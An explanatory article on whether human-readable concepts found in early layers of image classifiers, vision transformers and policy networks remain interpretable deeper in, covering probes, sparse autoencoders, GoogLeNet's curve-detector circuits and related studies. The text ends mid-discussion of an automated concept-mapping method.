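# Whether concepts found in early vision layers stay readable in deeper layers of image and policy networks

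## What is a concept-based interpretation, and what would it mean for it to scale with depth?

Concept-based interpretation explains what a neural network does by matching parts of its internal state to properties people can name, such as "vertical edge", "fur" or "dog's forehead". A neural network for images computes its output in a series of layers, each of which works on the numbers from the layer before it. People can name many of the units in the first layers, mostly as detectors of edges and colour contrasts. It is less clear what happens to those concepts many layers later, just before the network outputs "Labrador" or, if it plays a game, "jump".

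Whether concepts stay readable in later layers matters because knowing which edges a network detects explains almost nothing about its output. Vertical edges occur in door frames, tree trunks and the walls of a video-game level, so detecting them doesn't explain why a network labelled one photograph "Labrador" and another "wolf", or whether a game-playing network moves right because of a coin or the wall behind it. The features that determine these outputs are in the later layers.

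Engineers can build concepts into a network from the start, as in a concept bottleneck model, which computes its output from a list of concepts that its designers chose in advance. More often, nobody trained the network to use human concepts, so people have to look for them afterwards, which is harder.

### From pixels to activations

A colour image is a block of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel in its height × width grid. A convolutional neural network (CNN) transforms that block with filters, which are small grids of learned weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The first layer of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, has 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels and three colours deep, according to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep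 Neural Networks* (2021).

A smaller filter, three pixels by three, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right. Over a blank wall or a horizontal edge, the products cancel and the output is 0. Where the right-hand column is bright (1) and the other two are dark (0), the output is 3. An edge that goes from bright to dark gives a negative output, which most CNNs replace with zero (the ReLU operation).

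A filter's outputs across all positions form a channel, and its output at a single position is called a neuron or unit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* represents a layer as a cube, with image position along two axes and channels along the third. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) distinguishes two useful ways to slice this cube. Taking one channel gives a map of where its filter responded, while taking one position gives a vector of every channel's value there. Most of the methods below work on these activation vectors.

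The next layer applies its filters to the cube instead of the pixels, so the receptive field, which is the part of the image that can influence a given unit, grows. With 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7. The growth is faster if the network shrinks the grid along the way. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, starts from 224 × 224 positions with three colour values each. Later it has 28 × 28 positions with 512 channels, then 14 × 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 × 7 with 2,048, according to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Deep layers therefore have few positions and many channels, and a single unit can respond to much of the image.

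ResNet-50 also has residual connections. A residual block outputs x + r(x), where x is its input and r is the block's own computation, whereas an ordinary layer replaces x. Any part of x that r(x) does not cancel passes through unchanged, so an edge signal from an early layer can easily reach later ones.

Vision transformers (ViTs) rely on the same idea throughout. The one that Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, studied cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then update the tokens. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each patch's vector on its own. Both add their result to a running sum, the residual stream. If h is the stream before a block, then, leaving out some rescaling:

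h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is thus the original patch vector plus everything the blocks so far have added. Attention can link any two patches from the first block on, so a token's receptive field may cover the entire image almost immediately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains another difference from CNNs: no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates. None of the 768 numbers therefore has to mean anything by itself.

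A policy network maps observations, such as frames from a game or a camera, to actions. It usually begins with convolutional layers like those of a classifier. The policy output gives a probability for each available action, such as left, right or jump. The value output estimates the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a future reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some agents, including the Deep Q-Network behind *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), estimate a return for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the actions earn more reward, without labels for objects such as coins, walls or enemies.

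### Concepts and features

A concept here is a property of the input that a person can state and recognise. A feature is a direction or region in a layer's activations that responds to some property of the input, whether or not anyone can name that property. When a feature is a direction, its value is a weighted sum of the channels' activations, with fixed weights. A single channel is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

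Papers use "feature" and "concept" in different ways. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) always uses "feature" to mean a direction. Barez and colleagues call any reusable unit of information a concept, even if people have no word for it, and they expect changing a feature to change the network's behaviour. For the question of depth, it is more useful to limit "concept" to units that people can understand, since under the wider definition a deep layer could be full of concepts that no person understands.

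A practical reason to look beyond single channels is that combinations of them can identify concepts better. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained weighted combinations of AlexNet's channels to recognise or outline over a thousand labelled concepts. On average, the combinations outperformed the best single channel, by a factor of up to four for some colours. This advantage was present even in the first layer.

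### The basic tools

The simplest way to interpret a channel is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the channel most strongly. If they all show dog snouts, the analyst labels the channel "dog snout". *Network Dissection* (2017) made this systematic by comparing the regions where each channel responds with human annotations of those regions. Colours and textures dominated the two lowest convolutional layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. But top-activating images show only the extreme end of a channel's behaviour, which, as Fong and Vedaldi argued, favours cases that are easy to interpret but not typical. These images also don't establish that the channel has any effect on the output, a limitation that *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stresses for vision in particular. Testing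 for an effect requires an intervention, such as setting the channel to zero.

Feature visualisation synthesises an image that activates a chosen neuron or channel, rather than searching a dataset for one. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the activation, changes the image slightly, and repeats. This helps separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it in dataset images. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the channel but resembles nothing, so analysts add constraints such as jittering and rotating the image between steps. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applied the method to the classifier GoogLeNet, shows how a single optimised image can mislead. For one channel, the image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. A set of deliberately varied images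 suggested that the channel responded to fur texture instead, and dataset images supported this reading, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

With a linear probe, the analyst first picks a concept and then tests whether it can be read from a layer's activations. Using labelled images and a frozen network, the analyst takes the activation vector h at that layer and trains a classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the label. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes, compared them to thermometers placed along the network. They trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the object classes of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and the error fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but later layers arrange the information so that a weighted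 sum can read it. Likewise, if a linear probe cannot find an early concept such as edges in a deep layer, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. Even when a probe succeeds, it does not show that the network itself uses the information.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) needs no labels. The analyst stacks activation vectors from many positions as the columns of a matrix H and approximates it as H ≈ WA. W holds a small number of channel groups, A records how strongly each group is present at each position, and neither may contain negative numbers. Because the groups cannot cancel each other out, they tend to correspond to parts of a scene. *Understanding RL Vision* applied NMF to a network trained to play the video game CoinRun and found features that detect objects in the game. The method suits CNN layers after ReLU, which contain no negative values,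 better than it suits residual streams. Barez and colleagues add that it requires a lot of computation when there are many features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) aims at exactly such a long list. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a larger number of scores and keeps only a few of them. Its decoder rebuilds x from those few:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, b_pre is a learned offset, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Earlier SAEs kept the scores sparse by penalising their total size, which also shrank them all towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models, replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013).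 This lets the analyst set the number of active features directly. The SAE in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* has 8,192 features for an image encoder. It represents an image patch as a short weighted sum of features, such as a certain amount of feature 12 plus a certain amount of feature 4,071. The SAE doesn't name its features, so someone has to look at the images on which feature 4,071 responds and work out what they have in common.

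### Four fates of a vertical edge

A concept detected in the first layer, such as vertical edges, may still be present twenty layers later, in the sense that some direction in the deep layer tracks it and a probe can read it. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found signs of this in two large models trained without class labels, the self-supervised DINOv2 and iGPT, which learned by predicting the next pixel. They grouped images by edge density, warmth of colour and roughness of texture, then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer's activation space shared one of these properties with it. In the early layers of all four models they examined, the share was above 48%, compared with about 15% expected by chance. It stayed high into the late layers of DINOv2 and iGPT. Edge density is a cruder property than an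 edge at a given place and angle, so this is evidence more about the kind of information that survives than about any one detector.

The network may also combine the edge with other features to form a new concept. Adding the output of the dark-to-bright detector to that of a bright-to-dark one gives a feature that responds to vertical edges of either kind. Combining two such edges a fixed distance apart with a horizontal edge on top gives a feature that responds to door frames. Google Research's *Feature Visualization*, the blog post that announced the article on GoogLeNet, describes a similar progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The value of a composed feature may not show which of its components are present. For example, the door-frame feature can be zero whether the image contains no vertical edges or many.

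In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features (vertical edge, fur and blue sky) as directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the edge is present, at strength 1, a weighted sum along its direction gives 1 and the sums along the other two give −½, so the active feature is clear. Yet each individual neuron changes its value for at least two of the three features. If edge and fur occur together, the sum for each is ½ instead of 1. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Visualization* also describes a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Such polysemantic neurons are expected under superposition, but Barez and colleagues caution that they can have other causes.

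Finally, the network may have discarded the edge. A classifier can output "Labrador" with little information about the position of the kennel door. Sanghavi trained probes at every layer of the ViT to tell whether a patch contains a boundary that most human annotators had drawn, a slightly richer concept than an edge. Average precision, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.456 before the first block to 0.833 after the fifth, then fell to 0.617 after the twelfth. A probe on a network with random weights scored 0.593 at that last layer. Mahaut and Baroni's neighbour counts also dropped in the late layers of both classifiers in their comparison. Both results suggest that late layers discard edges, but neither proves that the edges can't be recovered. The probes tested only whether a weighted sum could read out the boundaries, and nearest neighbours reflect only the properties that dominate a layer.

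A concept can have several of these outcomes at once. One layer might contain a door-frame feature composed of vertical edges and also a weak representation of the edges themselves, in superposition with other features. The outcome can also vary with depth. In Sanghavi's ViT, probes read boundaries best in the middle layers, and after the last block they do only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. Telling the outcomes apart therefore takes a combination of tests, because a single probe score is seldom enough.

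### Describing what replaces the edge

The four fates concern the old concept, whose survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to be able to describe the deep layer's new features. A layer could discard every edge and still consist of features with plain names, like the detector for animals' foreheads in a ViT that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) documents. A layer could also keep every edge in readable form while people cannot describe the features that decide the classification. For an interpretation to scale with depth, people would have to be able to describe the features of each successive layer, up to those that drive the output, and explain how they arise from the features before them.

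A good description lets someone predict when the feature will respond to new images and when it will not. Gao and colleagues report a language-model feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave a high score to a description of it as responding to every "stop". Calling GoogLeNet's fur channel "dog" would be a similar mistake, because the label would give the right prediction for many dogs but the wrong one for the spoon.

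*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) scores vision SAEs by how well descriptions of their features predict activations. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model receives the captions and activation levels for five images that strongly activate a feature, and writes a description of the feature. The same or another language model then uses that description and the captions of ten other images to predict the feature's activation on every patch. Five of these images activate the feature strongly, and five are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

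The team compared this score with measures that researchers commonly report for SAEs, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between feature directions. The score did not correlate with any of them, nor did they correlate with one another. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a deep layer accurately from a few active features that people cannot describe. The score's weakness is that it depends entirely on captions. If a feature responds to a visible pattern that the captioning model leaves out, the description will seem to fail even if a person would have seen the pattern in the images.

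## Why are the first layers easy to read, and how completely have they been read?

People can read a network's first layer by looking at its weights. A first-layer filter has three weights for each pixel it covers, one each for red, green and blue, so the weights form a small colour picture. In AlexNet, most of these pictures show either stripes at some angle or a blob of one colour next to another.

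The picture also shows what the unit responds to most strongly, because among image patches of equal overall strength, the one with the same pattern as the filter gives the largest weighted sum. Feature visualisation is therefore unnecessary here. The small receptive field also makes the unit easier to read, because a patch this size can contain an edge or a change of colour but rarely a whole object.

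Neither advantage lasts beyond the first layer. In a small network that Farhadi and Pratt (2026) use in a lecture, the first layer has 16 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and three channels. The second has 20 filters of the same size, but each has 16 channels, too many to display as red, green and blue. They are shown instead as 320 grey squares, one for each channel of each filter. A bright spot in a square means a large weight on one first-layer channel, so its meaning depends on what that channel detects. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* shows the same change in LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits. Its first-layer filters look like edges, while those in the second layer are harder to interpret.

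*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) suggests using NMF to compress a deep filter's input channels to three, so that it can be viewed as a colour picture, like a first-layer filter. The picture shows whether the weights have any spatial structure. But the analyst must have already interpreted the previous layer to know what the three colours stand for, so a mistake in one layer can carry over into the next.

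### The same few filters everywhere

The striped pictures are Gabor filters, which consist of a wave that fades out with distance from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/s + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

Here θ sets the angle of the stripes, s their spacing, σ the size of the patch and φ the position of the stripes within it. If φ is 0, a bright stripe runs through the centre and the filter responds to a bright line. If φ is 90 degrees, the centre lies between a bright stripe and a dark one, and the filter responds to an edge. The 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges described earlier is a coarse version of this edge filter. Colour-contrast units, the other common kind in the first layer, respond to one colour beside a nearly opposite one, such as blue beside yellow.

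Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) write in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these two kinds are so common that anything else in the first layer makes researchers suspect a software bug or badly chosen training settings. They also tested whether early features are interchangeable between tasks. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied between one and seven of the first layers from one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half's classes. With one or two copied layers, accuracy was almost the same as for a network trained on those classes from the start. It dipped slightly with three and fell further with four to seven.

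Part of that fall came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during the original training. Accuracy dropped even when Yosinski and colleagues froze the first four or five layers and retrained the rest on the same classes. In layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features specific to the original classes.

The name "edge detector" is slightly too broad for a first-layer unit. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a weighted sum of red, green and blue values is likely to respond to an edge between particular colours. Detecting edges regardless of colour requires at least one more layer.

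### Why photographs produce edge filters

Gabor filters can arise without labels or any task at all. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain the simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They described a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns, I(x, y) ≈ Σ aᵢfᵢ(x, y), and looked for patterns that minimise the following cost (leaving out a scaling constant):

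E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢfᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the patch. The second, with S(a) = |a| or log(1 + a²), penalises many small coefficients more than a few large ones. For each patch, the program found the best coefficients and then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the error.

They trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. Nearly all of the patterns turned into small striped patches like Gabor filters, covering different positions, angles and scales. A long edge affects many pixels, but a few Gabor filters in the right places can account for most of it, so they make an efficient code.

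For comparison, Olshausen and Field looked at principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variance. These patterns spread across the whole patch and looked the same when computed from scrambled images that had the frequencies of natural photographs but not their edges. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it doesn't capture edges, which depend on the alignment of many pixels. Sparse coding is also related to the SAE, which Gorton (2024) describes as a variant of dictionary learning, a technique that goes back to Olshausen and Field.

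Classifiers usually have no such sparsity term in their training objective, so sparse coding can't fully explain their first layers. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly a trained first layer responds to each spatial frequency, from smooth gradients to fine detail. When the classifier VGG11 was trained from different random starting weights, the resulting profiles correlated at 0.97 or higher. Two experiments count against the explanation that these frequencies are the most useful for recognising objects. Networks trained on random labels developed nearly the same profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. And on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, VGG networks with a frozen, random first layer performed about as well as fully trained ones, because later layers compensated.

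Chowers and Weiss derived the profile mathematically for a simplified linear network. It depends on the correlations between pixels in the training images, the learning rate and the length of training. After long training, the filters boost the frequencies that are weak in photographs, which makes neighbouring outputs less alike. The profile can't show whether the filters are tidy Gabors, because mixing the filters with one another can leave it unchanged. The result for random first layers may not hold for larger images, since Yosinski and colleagues found that random lower layers did worse than trained ones on ImageNet.

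Still, a network's first layer seems to be readable largely because of what photographs are like. This gives us little reason to expect readable features in deeper layers, which depend more on the task.

### A catalogue of 1,056 units

In 2020 the Circuits project, a series of articles that includes *Visualizing Weights*, sorted every unit in the first five layers of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) into families. The researchers interpreted each unit by looking at its feature visualisation, the images that activated it, and its strongest connections to the layers before and after.

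The two expected families make up 85% of the first layer's 64 units, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. These filters are messier than those in newer networks, probably because GoogLeNet predates training techniques that help early layers learn. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, so one responds where the other doesn't.

The first position-tolerant edge detectors appear in the second layer, which has 64 units. These "complex Gabors" add up several first-layer Gabors, including the opposite pairs, so they respond to an edge at a certain angle even if it shifts slightly or its dark and bright sides swap. Neuroscientists call the corresponding neurons in the brain complex cells, and Olshausen and Field had left them as an open problem for their method. Other units in this layer respond to colour contrasts with similar tolerance.

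About a quarter of the third layer's 192 units detect lines, responding more to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves, corners and lines that spread apart, and one detector for very small circles. Many of its other units respond to textures, such as hatching. The shape detectors still respond moderately to incomplete shapes. For example, a line detector responds moderately when a short curve touches the line it detects.

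The fourth layer (256 units) adds detectors for larger curves, small circles, simple eyes and triangles. Some of its units respond to the absence of colour, because their large weights are almost all negative and any colour suppresses them. The names can mislead, though, since later layers seem to use the triangle detectors mostly to detect several edges at once.

This layer also contains high-low frequency detectors, a family with no everyday name, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. This pattern often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the contrast between the two sides persisted when the researchers synthesised deliberately varied images for each unit.

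Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something similar in mice, reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They trained CNNs to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. For each neuron, they used a model to synthesise 20 very different images that should activate it, then showed such images to the mice to check. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field responded to a fixed pattern and the other to a texture, regardless of how the texture was shifted. Most neurons responded more strongly when the texture had finer detail than the pattern. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with the units in GoogLeNet. This parallel suggests that high-low frequency detectors are useful for finding object boundaries and that the researchers who described them in GoogLeNet did not simply invent the category.

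The fifth layer (480 units) has detectors for object boundaries, which combine changes in colour, texture and detail, and rough detectors for very small heads. It also has detectors for spirals, S-shapes and fur that parts like the hair on a head. But many units in this layer have no simple description. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part, but they still respond to many other things.

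So the first five layers have been fully catalogued but not fully explained. The researchers described their families of units as ad hoc, suspected that some were real and others just convenient, and left open whether a different way of sorting the units would be better. They studied certain units in depth and gave others only a few minutes. Matching units to labelled concepts automatically, as Network Dissection does, would not have settled these questions. For example, one fifth-layer unit correlated best with cats but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

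The catalogue also leaves out features that no single channel represents. Gorton applied SAEs to the same five layers and found additional curve detectors at angles between those of the known ones.

### Ten curve detectors under test

To check one of these families thoroughly, researchers from the Circuits project studied ten curve detectors in the fifth layer. They set four conditions for calling the units curve detectors: curves themselves must cause each unit's response, each unit must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, no unit may have an important second function, and the ten units together must cover all orientations.

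Much of the work concerned unit 379. Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the researchers pushed it towards varied images. They then sampled photographs across the unit's full range of pre-ReLU values, including negative ones. The highest values came from clear curves, and weaker positive ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation. Many of the top-activating images showed clocks, which could have misled the researchers if they had looked only at those images. They multiplied the previous layer's activations by the unit's weights and found that the clocks' curved outlines caused the response.

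One researcher also sorted more than 800 images by hand into "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", without seeing the unit's activations. Strong activations nearly always came from curves, but the link was less clear for weak activations, which are far more common. When the researchers weighted each case by the strength of the response, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's activity. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, since visualising the unit's inputs often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. These visualisations are weaker evidence than the hand labels because they rely on the network's own features to identify curves.

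The more decisive tests used controlled images. As the researchers rotated photographs of curves, each unit's response rose to a peak at its preferred orientation and then fell, while the next unit's response rose. A plot of a unit's response against orientation is called its tuning curve. The ten units' tuning curves covered most orientations but left two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves in two directions partly fill these gaps.

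The team also drew curves with a program that could vary their orientation, radius, colour and filling. Some simple drawings activated unit 379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and filling made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the angle into an arc, so the unit probably doesn't respond to just any shape with the right orientation. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could alter the response by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore describes the unit's usual behaviour well but doesn't predict every response.

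The researchers expected to spend a week on the family and spent months, although their first impression of what the units do was right. Such tests also get harder in deeper layers. A program can draw a curve at any angle, but it's much less obvious how to draw every variation of a dog's forehead. Simple bars, for example, are unreliable for mapping receptive fields beyond the early and middle layers, because they activate deeper units less than natural images do.

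Even a unit's label becomes uncertain one layer later. A unit in the sixth layer seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it is better described as a detector for the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Early features in vision transformers

ViTs build similar early features from quite different components. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained SAEs on the residual streams of three ViTs and examined 200 features per layer by hand. These features are a sample of directions in the residual stream, whereas the GoogLeNet catalogue lists every unit.

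Many of the early features seemed impossible to interpret at first because they often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. When the researchers displayed the most strongly activating patches instead of the whole image, consistent patterns appeared, such as colours, lines and corners. Whether people can interpret a feature therefore depends partly on how it is displayed.

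One first-layer ViT feature responds to L-shaped corners that lie within a patch, but not to the same corners when a patch boundary cuts through them. A convolutional filter slides across the image, so it can detect a corner almost anywhere, whereas a ViT's patches have fixed borders. Attention could combine the pieces of a split corner, but it evidently doesn't for this feature. "Corner" is therefore a less accurate description of this feature than of a convolutional corner detector, even if similar-looking images activate both.

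Curve detectors appear in the second layer. The researchers generated images with a curve in each patch, varied its angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. Each feature responded around one angle, and together the features covered the full circle. The test repeats one done on GoogLeNet's curve detectors, and the result makes it much less likely that such detectors are a quirk of convolutional networks. But the test is narrower: it kept only the maximum across patches and curvatures, so it could not show which curves a feature misses, and it does not rule out responses to other shapes.

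ViTs also have position detectors, which respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what it shows. A convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere, so it gets little information about where it is. A ViT receives that information directly, as a set of numbers added to each token. To find position detectors, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity depends on position:

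I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

T is the number of patches, fₚ is how often the feature is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally common everywhere scores 0. The researchers counted features above 0.05 as position detectors, and other reasonable thresholds gave similar results because the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. Together, the detectors cover the whole image. Those in early layers respond to exact locations, while those in deeper layers respond to broader areas, probably because attention mixes information from different patches.

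## How are early features combined into later ones?

The weights between two successive layers of a convolutional network show how it builds the later features from the earlier ones, but only to someone who has already interpreted the units in both layers. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares an uninterpreted network to program code with variables such as "is_line" and "is_curve" but without their definitions, which the weights supply.

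### Weights as spatial templates

In a layer with 5 × 5 filters, 25 weights connect a given channel to any one channel in the previous layer. Arranged in a grid, these weights form a spatial template. A positive weight means the earlier feature raises the later unit's activation when it is present at that position. A negative weight means the feature lowers the activation, and a weight near zero means the feature has little effect there.

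In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between earlier and later curve detectors in GoogLeNet. When an early detector and a later one prefer the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve that lie end to end along a longer one. When the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. This pattern of weights rotates with the later unit's orientation, so someone who understands one curve detector understands most of what the other nine do.

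*Curve Detectors* reports that when test images showed angles instead of curves, unit 379 responded if either arm of the angle lay along its preferred curve, and most strongly if both did. A straight arm produces part of the response because it matches part of the unit's template.

The templates are slightly simplified. Many of GoogLeNet's filters work in two steps, first reducing the number of channels and then applying the 5 × 5 grid. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights from the two steps together, ignoring the ReLU between the steps. Each unit also has many small weights whose role they could not explain.

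### Four small circuits

GoogLeNet's position-tolerant edge detectors, the "complex Gabors", are the simplest case because their layer uses 1 × 1 filters. Each earlier channel gets a single weight, so only the choice of channels matters. Suppose a first-layer Gabor filter computes v at some position. The filter with the opposite sign computes −v. After ReLU, and leaving out each unit's bias (a constant added to its weighted sum), a unit that adds the two gets:

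max(v, 0) + max(−v, 0) = |v|

The sum is the same whichever side of the edge is dark. It also tolerates some movement. As a striped pattern slides across the receptive field, v alternates between positive and negative, and when one filter outputs zero, the opposite one responds. Both output zero when v changes sign, but a second pair with shifted stripes can respond there. If the first pair contributes |cos φ| and the second |sin φ|, their sum stays between 1 and about 1.4.

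Two layers later, small-circle detectors combine tiny curve detectors with a primitive circle detector. An arc that opens downward belongs at the top of a circle and one that opens upward belongs at the bottom, so the positive weights for each curve detector must be on a different side of the template. The same arcs in the wrong places would not produce a strong response, but three quarters of a circle would still produce a moderate one.

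The black-and-white detectors in the same layer work by subtraction. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of colour features, such a unit computes roughly:

max(b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …, 0)

The unit outputs b when no colour is present. Logically, it computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)". This may help with classification if greyscale photographs are more common in some ImageNet classes than in others, and a later unit does respond to black-and-white portraits.

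The boundary detectors in the fifth layer add up several cues, the most important of which seems to come from the high-low frequency detectors. It makes little difference whether the finer detail is on the left or the right. These units could easily be mistaken for edge or curve detectors from their feature visualisations and top-activating images, so their weights were needed to show that they detect something else.

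Three operations recur in these circuits. With inputs that are either 0 or 1, a single unit can carry out each of them:

| Operation | What the unit computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (A and B) | max(A + B − 1, 0) | Arcs in the right places form a circle |
| Union over cases (A or B) | A + B | Edges with either side dark |
| Negation (not A) | max(1 − A, 0) | Absence of colour |

A unit that responds only when all of its inputs are active (a conjunction) can have the same weights as one that responds when any of them is active (a union), with only the bias differing. Telling them apart therefore requires the bias and the typical size of the activations as well as the weight template. Real units often fall between the two because their inputs vary continuously. The weights alone also don't distinguish a union of related cases from a mixture of unrelated ones, so that distinction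 requires further tests.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

If this way of reading weights is right, a person should be able to write the weights for a curve detector without copying them from the trained network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits*. One of them set all the weights in a circuit of around 50,000 parameters by hand, without looking at the original values.

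The hand-built circuit follows the same stages as the learned one. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into detectors for clean lines and small curves, which combine into detectors for larger curves. At each stage, a unit has positive weights for the simpler shape along the outline of the more complex one. The work was easier than you might expect from the number of parameters, because most families consist of rotated copies of nearly the same unit, which cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

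The learned circuit's curve detectors also become more selective in later layers. *Curve Detectors* reports that those in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in the fifth layer do not. The negative weights from detectors for opposing curves would produce this change.

Cammarata and colleagues showed drawn curves to hand-coded neurons and to the network's original ones, and the two sets responded much alike across a range of radii and orientations. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, adds that inserting the hand-coded neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance.

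This is stronger evidence than convincing pictures, because a description that left out an essential step would not have produced a working detector. But the copy worked less well across different colours and textures, which hardly affect the real curve detectors. The hand-written algorithm therefore explains how the units recognise shape better than it explains how they ignore colour and texture. It also leaves out the additional curve detectors that Gorton found with SAEs.

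### From curves to dog heads

Olah and colleagues found the same operations in deeper layers of GoogLeNet. One circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. Over three of these layers, separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads, and the two pathways inhibit each other. Units in the next layer combine the pathways in a union over cases, responding to heads facing either direction.

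The templates show that the arrangement of parts matters. Units for a head joined to a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. Where the pathways merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place whichever way the dog faces. A simpler network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. GoogLeNet may do some of this too, since parts of the head also influence the later units directly, bypassing the left and right pathways.

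In deep layers, reading weights has an advantage over testing units with controlled images, which for a dog-head detector would require a 3D model of a dog. Reading the weights between two units takes no more effort in a deep layer than in an early one, provided that people can identify what both units detect. Often they can't. For example, GoogLeNet has a unit that detects cars from windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs.

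### Mapping concepts across a whole network

Analysts can't read every template in a large network by hand. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) automates a related analysis of groups of similar activations instead of single channels. The method takes 50 images of one class, such as "tow truck", and divides them into regions according to the network's activations. It starts at the deepest chosen layer and splits each region further in earlier layers. Within each layer, it then clusters similar regions from different images and treats each cluster as a concept.

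To connect an early concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the early concept's regions from random images, which gives a direction in the early layer. For each region that belongs to the later concept, they calculate whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster. The connection's weight is the share of regions where it would. A weight of 0.9 means that the step would bring the activations closer for 90% of the regions, though the change could be tiny in all of them.

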